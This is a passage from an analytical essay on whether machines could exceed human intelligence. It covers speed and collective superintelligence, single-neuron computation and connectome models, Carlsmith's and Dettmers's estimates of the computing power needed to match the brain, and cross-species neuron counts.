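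|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 years | 11 years |
| 1 per cent | 11 years | 101 years |
| 10 per cent | 101 years | 1,001 years |

If 1 per cent of the project is sequential, a single copy has to do 100 worker-years of work, which takes 10 years even at ten times human speed, while the other 999 copies wait. Speed therefore matters more than the number of copies for this kind of work, although neither shortens delays in the outside world, such as a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

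The same reasoning applies to Good's intelligence explosion. If AI systems do a fraction *p* of the work of designing better AI in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the process becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Raising *p* from 50 to 51 per cent increases the speed-up only from 2 to about 2.04, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it from 50 to 100. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who credit the point to Hanson, add that the human bottleneck disappears at 100 per cent.

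Copies are also bad at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer overlooks a certain type of error 10 per cent of the time. Three people who make their mistakes independently will all overlook the same error only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three copies that overlook exactly the same errors will miss it 10 per cent of the time, just as one would. Most cases lie somewhere between the two. If *n* workers estimate a quantity and average their answers, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is about as accurate as one from

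*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent workers. For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.3. The company can lower the correlation by giving the copies different information or different methods. But if they pool what they learn by averaging, they keep the same weights, along with any errors that those weights cause.

### Is a faster mind more intelligent?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Adapting an example from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh accepts that faster computers have helped AI by letting it learn from more data, but he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence also depends on. He still expected machines to exceed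 human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of writing, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tested whether a dog could learn to play decent chess if its training lasted thousands of years. Perhaps it could, he suggests, since a dog's neural network is very similar to a person's. He argues that brain structures may be less specialised than they seem, because other animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and some people who lack most of their brain tissue think almost normally. He adds that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster, and that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would get a higher score.

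The processor is a poor comparison, because a programmer would supply it with software for recognising speech. Speeding up the dog gives it more time to think but no method for playing chess. The point about tests holds only for questions that the person could eventually answer. Yampolskiy himself had argued earlier that faster hardware mostly makes a system run faster, and that the system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself. Only his appeal to very long training seriously challenges Walsh's example, and no one knows how much a dog could learn in a thousand years.

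Even if Walsh is right about the dog, his example doesn't weaken Muehlhauser and Salamon's case. It shows that speed may not be enough to bring a machine up to human level, but their case assumes a machine already at that level. A person who could do a year's thinking in five weeks would have a large advantage without being any cleverer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge considers the reverse, a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain. He thinks this is farfetched, but he describes such a mind as slow, not less intelligent.

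The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in another chapter of the collection by Eden and colleagues, disputes the forecast that machines will think ever faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that if Moore's law continued, the speed of artificial intelligences would double at least every two years. Fourteen years after reaching human level, they could think more than 100 times as fast as people, since seven doublings give a factor of 128. Proudfoot objects that Moore's projections were about chips and give no reason to expect a computer's thought to speed up at the same rate. For example, a program that spends half its time waiting for data from memory runs only a third faster when the processor doubles in speed. This is a good objection to Bostrom's timetable, but it doesn't apply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who say they do not assume faster computers mean faster thought. It also doesn't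 rule out faster thought in principle, because a machine will finish the same program sooner if all its parts, including memory, speed up.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter examines whether that would make it more intelligent. He imagines people who live as software inside a simulated world. If their computer runs twice as fast, their thoughts and their surroundings speed up together, and the only change they notice is that the world outside appears slower. If only their thoughts speed up, they have longer to think between events and should make better decisions. But they also get less new information for each hour of thinking, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

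More computing improves some kinds of program. A chess program that searches further ahead usually finds better moves. But Hutter points out that many learning programs stop improving before they reach the best possible performance, however much computing they get. In a simple enough game, no player can improve beyond a certain point. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that two players can differ only in how quickly they move. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

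Hutter is more definite that each person's intelligence stays bounded if extra computing only adds people to the simulated world. The society might invent things faster, and one might call it more intelligent as a whole, as people say of an ant colony. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

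In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster.

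Speed is the clearest case of a difference in degree, because a clock can measure it. If someone recorded the reasoning of a pure speed superintelligence and replayed it slowly enough, a person could follow it, since it would contain nothing that a person could not have thought. A collective also differs from an individual in degree, at least in the number of minds. Yet machines have these advantages because of a difference in kind, by the definition that Darwin's contrast suggests. Unlike what a brain has learned, what a computer has learned can be separated from its hardware and copied exactly.

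The 1,000 copies would not amount to a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's condition that such a system must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Large companies already use more than 10,000 worker-years of labour each year. If a company counts as a cognitive system, the group of copies would have to be far larger or far better organised to meet Bostrom's condition.

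Quality is harder to classify. One could argue that it is only a difference in speed, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand. At one operation a second, the person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of a program that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The guide's summary excludes this, because it describes work that people cannot do in practice. The person also wouldn't need to understand the program's results, so carrying it out would show the program's quality rather than the person's.

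Of the advantages Muehlhauser and Salamon list, editing is the most likely to produce a gain in quality, because it can change how a system thinks and not only how fast or in how many places. But someone, or the machine itself, has to discover which changes would help. The clearest evidence that large gains in quality are possible comes from animals. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he extrapolates from this to much more intelligent machines. A defender of the reply who uses this evidence is again relying on the trend in brains, and the weak form of the objection applies to quality in a way it does not apply to speed or copies.

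## How much of the brain's physical detail its function needs

Experiments can test part of the disagreement between Bray and Koene. Bray expects the brain's function to depend on fine biological detail, while Koene expects simple neuron models to be enough if they match real neurons' inputs and outputs. Both could be partly right, because a model can leave out a cell's chemistry and still need a complicated formula to match what the cell does. The evidence comes from single neurons, from animals whose wiring researchers have mapped, and from estimates of how much computing a model brain would need.

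### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. The simplest models treat dendrites as plain wires, so inputs add up at the cell body and the neuron fires if the total is high enough. A model neuron like this cannot compute exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, a review of research on dendrites, notes that the first artificial neural networks could compute AND, OR and NOT but not exclusive-or, which required more layers.

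Suppose that a unit gives 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, and 0 when it is not. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- *b* ≤ 0, when neither input is on
- *w*₁ + *b* > 0, when only the first is on
- *w*₂ + *b* > 0, when only the second is on
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, when both are on

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. No choice of weights makes both true.

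A single human neuron may be able to do what this unit cannot. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They put one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its main dendrite. When they injected current into the dendrite, it often produced its own spikes, which depended on calcium entering the cell. Nobody had described such spikes in the cortical neurons of any other mammal.

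An ordinary spike has about the same height however strong the stimulus, but these dendritic spikes were tallest when the current only just reached the threshold, and they shrank as it rose further. Gidon and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to recordings from 12 dendrites and found an average decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. On that curve, a spike at twice the threshold current has only e^(−1/0.39), or about 8 per cent, of its full height.

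This response is enough to compute exclusive-or. Either of two inputs alone can bring the dendrite to its threshold and produce a tall spike, but both together overshoot the threshold and the spike nearly disappears. However, Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this only in a computer model of the neuron, with 25 synapses for each input. In living tissue they used an electrode instead of two sets of synapses. In 20 of the 37 cells they tested, the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire, so the dendrite's result may not always reach other neurons. In a news item that ECN Berlin republished, Matthew Larkum, who led the work, said that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, and that information was lacking on how they operate when the whole brain is active.

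Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested how robust the effect is in models of three human neurons with different shapes. The models computed exclusive-or when the inputs arrived at random times, whether the synapses sat close together on one branch or were spread over several. They failed when all the synapses were active at the same instant. In the models, steady input from both sources held the dendrite at a high voltage, and calcium spikes that started from that voltage were small. Because Li and colleagues took their description of the calcium spike from the 2020 experiments, their result is not independent evidence that living neurons compute exclusive-or. It does show that testing a neuron only with simultaneous inputs could miss the ability.

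These findings favour Bray on one point. A model that treats dendrites as wires would give the wrong output for some inputs because it leaves out a particular kind of calcium channel. But a simple repair is to replace the unit's rising function with a function *f* that rises and then falls, such as *f*(0) = 0, *f*(1) = 1 and *f*(2) = 0. Then *f*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) is exclusive-or. Three ordinary units can also compute exclusive-or if one computes OR, another computes "not both", and the third fires when both of the others do. The model needs a different formula or a few more units, but it doesn't need calcium, as one would expect from Koene's system identification.

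### An artificial network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how many ordinary artificial units it takes to imitate one neuron in full. They sent random patterns of input to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from layer 5 of the cortex. They recorded the model's responses and trained artificial networks to predict them one millisecond at a time. An accurate imitation took seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units in total. This fits the 600 to 900 artificial neurons per cortical neuron that the researchers' institute reports in ELSC's *In the Spotlight*. The journal version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

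The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this result in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He reports that the network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. On spikes it scored 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This means that when the network compares a millisecond that contains a spike with one that doesn't, it rates the first as more likely to contain a spike 99 per cent of the time. Because most milliseconds contain no spike, a network with this score could still predict many spikes that don't occur.

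Most of the complexity came from one type of molecule. NMDA receptors are channels at the synapse that let current through only when the right chemical arrives and the voltage is already high enough. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the currents through these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the reduced model. Bray had complained that modellers ignore the hundreds of kinds of protein in a synapse, and here one kind determines whether a small network is enough. But the large network reproduces the receptors' effect using only multiplication, addition and a simple function, so the experiment supports Bray about how complicated a neuron is and Koene about how one can model it.

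The network imitated a computer model of a neuron rather than a living cell. Training it on a living cell would require recording from all of the cell's synapses at once, or stimulating them all in a chosen pattern, and nobody can do either. The imitation also left out learning. Seven layers is an upper limit, because a smaller network that nobody has found yet might imitate the model as well.

Simulating a neuron with a seven-layer network does not show that the neuron can do whatever the network can. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, although a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a real neuron something such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. ELSC leaves it to future research to determine which of these capabilities the brain actually uses.

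Several much simpler models also predict neurons' behaviour fairly well. In one study that Carlsmith cites, a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed neuron model's behaviour, while a one-layer network explained 82 per cent. In another, a model of cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, predicted about 95 per cent of their activity while a rat performed a memory task. These results favour Koene, but many studies of this kind use isolated tissue or inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. A neuron model that predicts most spikes correctly might still miss the ones that matter, just as someone could predict the volume, pauses and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

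### Wiring and activity in whole circuits

Errors in a model of one neuron may cancel out or build up when thousands of neurons interact, so researchers also need to test models of whole circuits. One of the smallest well-understood circuits is a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and related animals. Carlsmith reports that models without dendrites reproduce its rhythms. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythm, which suggests that a model need not get every strength and property right. These findings support Koene's view. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also keep transitions between rhythms smooth, and that most models fail to capture this.

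The roundworm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them, since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the map predicts what the neurons do. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and watched the others using a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell. They measured whether a signal passed from one neuron to the other in 23,433 pairs.

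The signals differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also affect others they are not directly connected to, by releasing chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells. Some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms that could not release these chemicals normally. Some of the chemical signals took effect in less than a second, so they are not all slow background influences.

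This is probably the best experimental support for Bray, who had criticised models for leaving out such chemical signals. It shows that a map of synapses is not enough, even for a tiny nervous system. The finding is less of a problem for Koene, who requires a model to match what passes between neurons by any route. The atlas measures inputs and outputs, and it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. A modeller could use those measurements without working out the chemistry behind each signal.

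Models of the fruit fly have done better with wiring alone. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of a fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The connectome determined which neurons were connected and how strongly, and the chemical each neuron was likely to release determined whether it excited or inhibited others. The neurons were otherwise alike. Each added up its inputs, gradually lost charge, and fired on reaching a threshold. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies largely confirmed these predictions.

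In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome gave them the wiring but not the electrical properties of the cells or the exact strength of the synapses. They estimated these by training the network to detect motion in videos, as engineers train an artificial network. The activity of the model's cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the training had used no recordings of neural activity.

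Both fly models support Koene's view, because they predict real activity with very simple neurons. But each covers only some of what a fly does. Feeding and motion detection rely on fairly direct pathways from the senses, where wiring is likely to matter most. The whole-brain model has no learning and no drifting chemical signals, so it cannot represent how hunger changes a fly's response to sugar. The worm and fly results are therefore compatible. Wiring and simple neurons can explain a quick reaction to a stimulus even if chemistry determines the animal's state.

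Nobody has a complete connectome of a mammal's brain. The largest detailed map that also includes recorded activity is in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025). It covers a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue for the microscope, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Modellers therefore have the wiring and activity of the same cells, which they need for a test like the one on the fly's visual system. The map alone doesn't support either side. It also shows the wiring at only one moment, and many of its fibres come from neurons outside the block.

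In *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*, Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) simulated the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and its neurons had branches and ion channels, which IBM's cat-sized simulation lacked. This weakens the claim that such detail takes too much computing power to include, at least for a mouse. But the researchers aimed to show that the program could run at this size, and the simulated cortex did not have to see, move or learn anything.

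### Carlsmith's estimate

The computing power needed to run a model of the brain depends largely on how much detail the model needs. Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts, though not a representative sample. Like Koene, he reasons that a model has to reproduce only the signals that cells send to one another, and can summarise the rest.

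Most of these signals are spikes that arrive at synapses, so he multiplies three quantities:

1. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.
3. A computer needs 1 to 100 FLOPs to work out the effect of one spike.

The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is in the lower part of this range.

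Neurons fire less often on average than many people assume. Recordings often show them firing several times a second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss nearly silent ones. Energy sets a stricter limit on the average, since by one estimate Carlsmith cites, 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The low value for the third quantity comes from treating each spike that arrives at a synapse as a single addition, in which the program adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. A real synapse sometimes fails to release its chemical, and the current it lets through rises and falls over several milliseconds. One researcher allowed 40 FLOPs for that rise and fall, and Carlsmith allowed 100 to leave room for whatever else might matter.

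This calculation assumes that an idle synapse needs no computation. If a program instead updates every synapse a thousand times a second, it makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOPs per update.

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This may add substantially to the computation, even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, because a program may have to check each neuron every millisecond or more often but needs to process a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith compared several models, including Izhikevich's two-equation model and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of the ion channels that produce a spike.

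| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two equations | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Detailed model that the network imitates | Perhaps 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ |

The figure for the seven-layer network follows from its size. Its first layer feeds input from 1,278 synapses over 35 milliseconds to 128 units, which requires 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications. The other six layers require 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

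Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than detailed enough, so he estimates that firing also takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning might double the total if the brain's method needs about as much computation as the one engineers use for artificial networks, but the estimates are so rough that the overall range stays the same. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

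He doesn't claim much precision for these figures. He is not a neuroscientist, and neuroscientists don't agree on which neuron model is good enough or how the brain learns. The estimate also counts only arithmetic, though memory is often the tighter limit. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synapse strengths in one of his simulations. He did not have that much, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

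### Dettmers's figure and the cost of dendrites

Carlsmith also lists a 2015 estimate by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers of about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range and 100 million times the bottom. In 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, and cost around $1 billion. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would have taken about 2,500 such machines, at a cost of about $2.5 trillion.

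Dettmers and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what happens between the synapse and the cell body. Dettmers treats a neuron as something like a small artificial network. He argues that each dendrite filters its inputs over space and time and can produce its own spikes, so a single incoming spike sets off a lot of computation. Assuming 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one spike a second, his total of 10²¹ FLOP/s works out to a million FLOPs per spike, whereas Carlsmith allows at most 100.

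Dettmers also assumes that neurons fire much faster, most of them between 50 and 1,000 times a second. At 200 spikes a second, the same total is 5,000 FLOPs per spike. The energy estimate that Carlsmith cites is good evidence against such rates as an average for the whole brain. If Dettmers's total is proportional to the firing rate, correcting the rate from 200 spikes a second to 1 would reduce the total to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The remaining difference depends on the dendrites.

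Carlsmith gives an argument, from the AI researcher Dario Amodei, that dendrites can't add very much. Consider a neuron with 1,000 synapses. A model without dendrites needs 1,000 additions and then a final function, say 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the synapses among 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies a function of its own before passing the result to the cell body. The total is

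10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs,

only 11 per cent more. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branches than inputs, and even with one branch for every synapse the cost rises only about elevenfold.

The argument depends, however, on the model without dendrites already processing every synapse at every step. In his own estimate, Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, the neuron gets an average of one spike per millisecond, which may take a single FLOP to process. Updating 100 branches every millisecond at 10 FLOPs each would then take 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond. The compute that dendrites add therefore depends heavily on whether a program has to keep updating branches that have received no new input. Carlsmith names dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in the compute needed to model firing.

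The result from Beniaguev and colleagues is the best evidence for a figure as high as Dettmers's, since it gives almost the same total by a different method. Carlsmith gives it limited weight because it was a single unpublished study at the time and a smaller network might work as well. The exclusive-or experiments are much weaker evidence for a high figure. They show that a dendrite can compute a surprising function, but that function just rises and then falls, which takes only a few FLOPs to compute.

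Physics offers a rough check. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power no more than about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A brain that did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s would have to work close to this limit, even if each FLOP erased only one bit. Real neurons seem to be far less efficient. One study that Carlsmith cites estimates that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum energy. This makes Dettmers's figure look too high but doesn't rule it out, because the limit applies only to the bits that a brain erases, and a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

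### What would settle the question

Experts often reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they start from different assumptions. Carlsmith found that some begin with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that more detail is necessary, while others begin with the complexity of the living cell and ask for proof that a given detail can be left out. Neither kind of proof exists for most of the brain, so both sides can keep their assumptions.

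An experiment could break this deadlock by adding detail to a model in stages and comparing each version with the living animal. The worm is the obvious place to begin. Researchers would:

1. Build a model from the worm's wiring and simple neurons, and give it a simulated body.
2. Compare it with real worms in situations that played no part in building it, including learning, hunger and the loss of particular neurons.
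3. Add the drifting chemical signals, then more realistic neurons, then the chemistry inside the cells.
4. Find the stage at which further detail stops improving the match.

If, before the third step was complete, the model matched a real worm as closely as one worm matches another, Koene would be right about worms. If the match kept improving until the model included most of the chemistry, Bray would be right about them.

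In 2020 this experiment was still far off. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Computing power did not seem to be the main barrier. Success with worms would still leave some doubt about people, whose cortical neurons have far larger dendrites and perhaps kinds of spike that other animals lack. A model of a piece of mammalian cortex would settle the matter for human brains if it passed a similar test, predicting how the living tissue responds to new stimuli and how it changes as it learns.

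Such a result would establish what it takes to emulate a brain, but not what it takes to build an intelligent machine of some other design. Carlsmith compares his method to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, if emulating a brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, another kind of program might do the same intellectual work with much less computation, as computers already do with long division.

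A low estimate would be just as inconclusive. Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough for an emulation, anyone with a computer that fast would still need either a scan of a brain or some other kind of program. The estimate doesn't measure how hard such a program would be to write or train.

The brain might use close to the minimum amount of computing needed for some tasks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least a few tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. A machine of any design would then need roughly as much computing as the brain does for those tasks, and the amount of detail inside a neuron would matter to any engineer trying to match human performance on them. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and nobody has identified the tasks.

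## Whether trends in brain size carry over to machines

The argument from brain growth is that more brain went with more intelligence in animals, so more computing should go with more intelligence in machines. The animal trend is harder to describe than this suggests, and researchers have now measured trends in machines too. Forecasters have also used brains to predict computers since at least the 1980s, so we can check their early predictions.

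### Counting neurons

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, so weight alone cannot explain why people are more intelligent than elephants. Biologists long compared brain size with body size instead. On that measure, the human brain is seven or eight times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on the same measure, even though gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

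Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argues for counting neurons instead. Her group turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of loose cell nuclei, counts the neurons' nuclei in small samples, and multiplies up. The counts follow different rules in different groups of animals:

rodents: brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.55

primates: brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.056

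A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because rodent neurons get bigger as they become more numerous. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so the same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion, which is more than three times as many neurons per gram. This is a problem for Moravec's table of animals, which is based on the assumption that a gram of nervous tissue does the same amount of computing in every species.

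Herculano-Houzel used the two rules to predict what a brain of human size should contain.

| Neurons, in billions | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human neuron count is only about 7 per cent below the prediction for a primate. She concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, which is good support for premise 2 of the argument from brain growth, that brains grew mostly by adding more of the same components. But the total is this close to the prediction because two larger errors largely cancel. The human cortex has about a third fewer neurons than the rule predicts, which she calls slightly below expectations, and the cerebellum has about an eighth more.

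The human count is also uncertain. It comes from the brains of four men, and Goriely (2024) calculates in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that a sample this small is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. Another team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Those brains were lighter, but the primate rule still predicts about 81 billion for their weight. Goriely warns against building scaling laws on such counts. Even the lower average, though, is far above the 11 billion or so that the rodent rule predicts for brains of the women's weight.

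Elephants show that a total neuron count isn't enough either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. Humans have more neurons in the cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants.

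Biologists first compared brain weight, then brain weight relative to body weight, then the number of neurons, and then the number of neurons in the cortex. They replaced each measure after it failed to match people's ideas of which animals are clever, so the human lead on the latest one is weaker evidence that it tracks intelligence than it seems. Comparisons that leave humans out are better evidence. Herculano-Houzel cites a meta-analysis that found absolute brain size best predicted cognitive ability among non-human primates.

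Even among primates, the trend shows that ability rises with the number of neurons, but not how fast. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts a chimpanzee's brain at 28 billion neurons and a gorilla's at 33 billion. Herculano-Houzel points out that humans should have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, but she doesn't expect the two steps to bring equal gains in ability. She thinks that because neurons work in combination, ability may rise much faster than their number, perhaps with thresholds. So even if brains and computers followed the same rule, a forecaster couldn't use brains to predict what tripling a computer's size would do.

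She also warns against applying the trend to individuals, citing a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general cognitive ability within families. Muehlhauser and Salamon relied partly on differences between individuals when they mentioned that brain size correlates with IQ.

### A break between human and animal minds

Herculano-Houzel thinks it increasingly likely that humans differ from other animals in the extent and combination of their abilities rather than in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli disagree in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that human and animal brains are biologically continuous, but argue that there is a discontinuity between human and animal minds.

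Many animals can learn relations they perceive directly, such as whether two shapes look alike. According to Penn and colleagues, only humans reason about relations between relations. A young child can understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a bird looks nothing like a dog.

Some experiments seem to show animals doing this. In one kind of test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mismatched pair, CD. If the first pair is mismatched, it has to choose the other mismatched pair. Apes and baboons have passed versions of this test, and so have pigeons when each display held many objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without the concept of sameness, by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one whose variety is closest to the first.

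A standard measure of variety, entropy, makes this explanation testable. A display of *n* different icons has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, and a display of identical icons has none:

- 16 different icons: log₂ 16 = 4 bits
- 2 different icons: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- any number of identical icons: 0 bits

Cutting the display from 16 icons to 2 leaves the variety in "same" displays at zero but makes "different" displays much harder to tell from them. In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the task with 16 icons. When the researchers cut the number to 2, the people's scores hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" ones, as one would expect if they were judging variety. With only two baboons, the experiment gives evidence about how baboons can pass the test, but it hardly proves that no animal can do more.

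Three replies to Penn and colleagues explain the break in ways that matter for machines. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) says that the gap looks like a break because all our closest relatives have died out. If he is right, living species are a poor guide to how gradual the change was. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) asks whether external systems of symbols produce the break. A machine that learns from human writing would get much of the benefit of such symbols without inventing them. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might do better if they had the early experiences that prepare children for relational thought.

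The break would not separate humans from computers. Penn and colleagues describe it as a difference in how closely a mind approximates a physical symbol system, which manipulates structured symbols by rule. The concept comes from early AI, and an ordinary computer program fits it better than any brain does. Their view is a problem for premise 1, that more brain brought more intelligence, because it implies that our ancestors gained a new way of representing things as well as more neurons. They could be right even if Herculano-Houzel's counts are correct, since the same number of neurons can do very different work. Yudkowsky similarly attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to algorithms.

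### A law fitted to machines

Developers of language models, programs that learn to predict text, have measured their own trend. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

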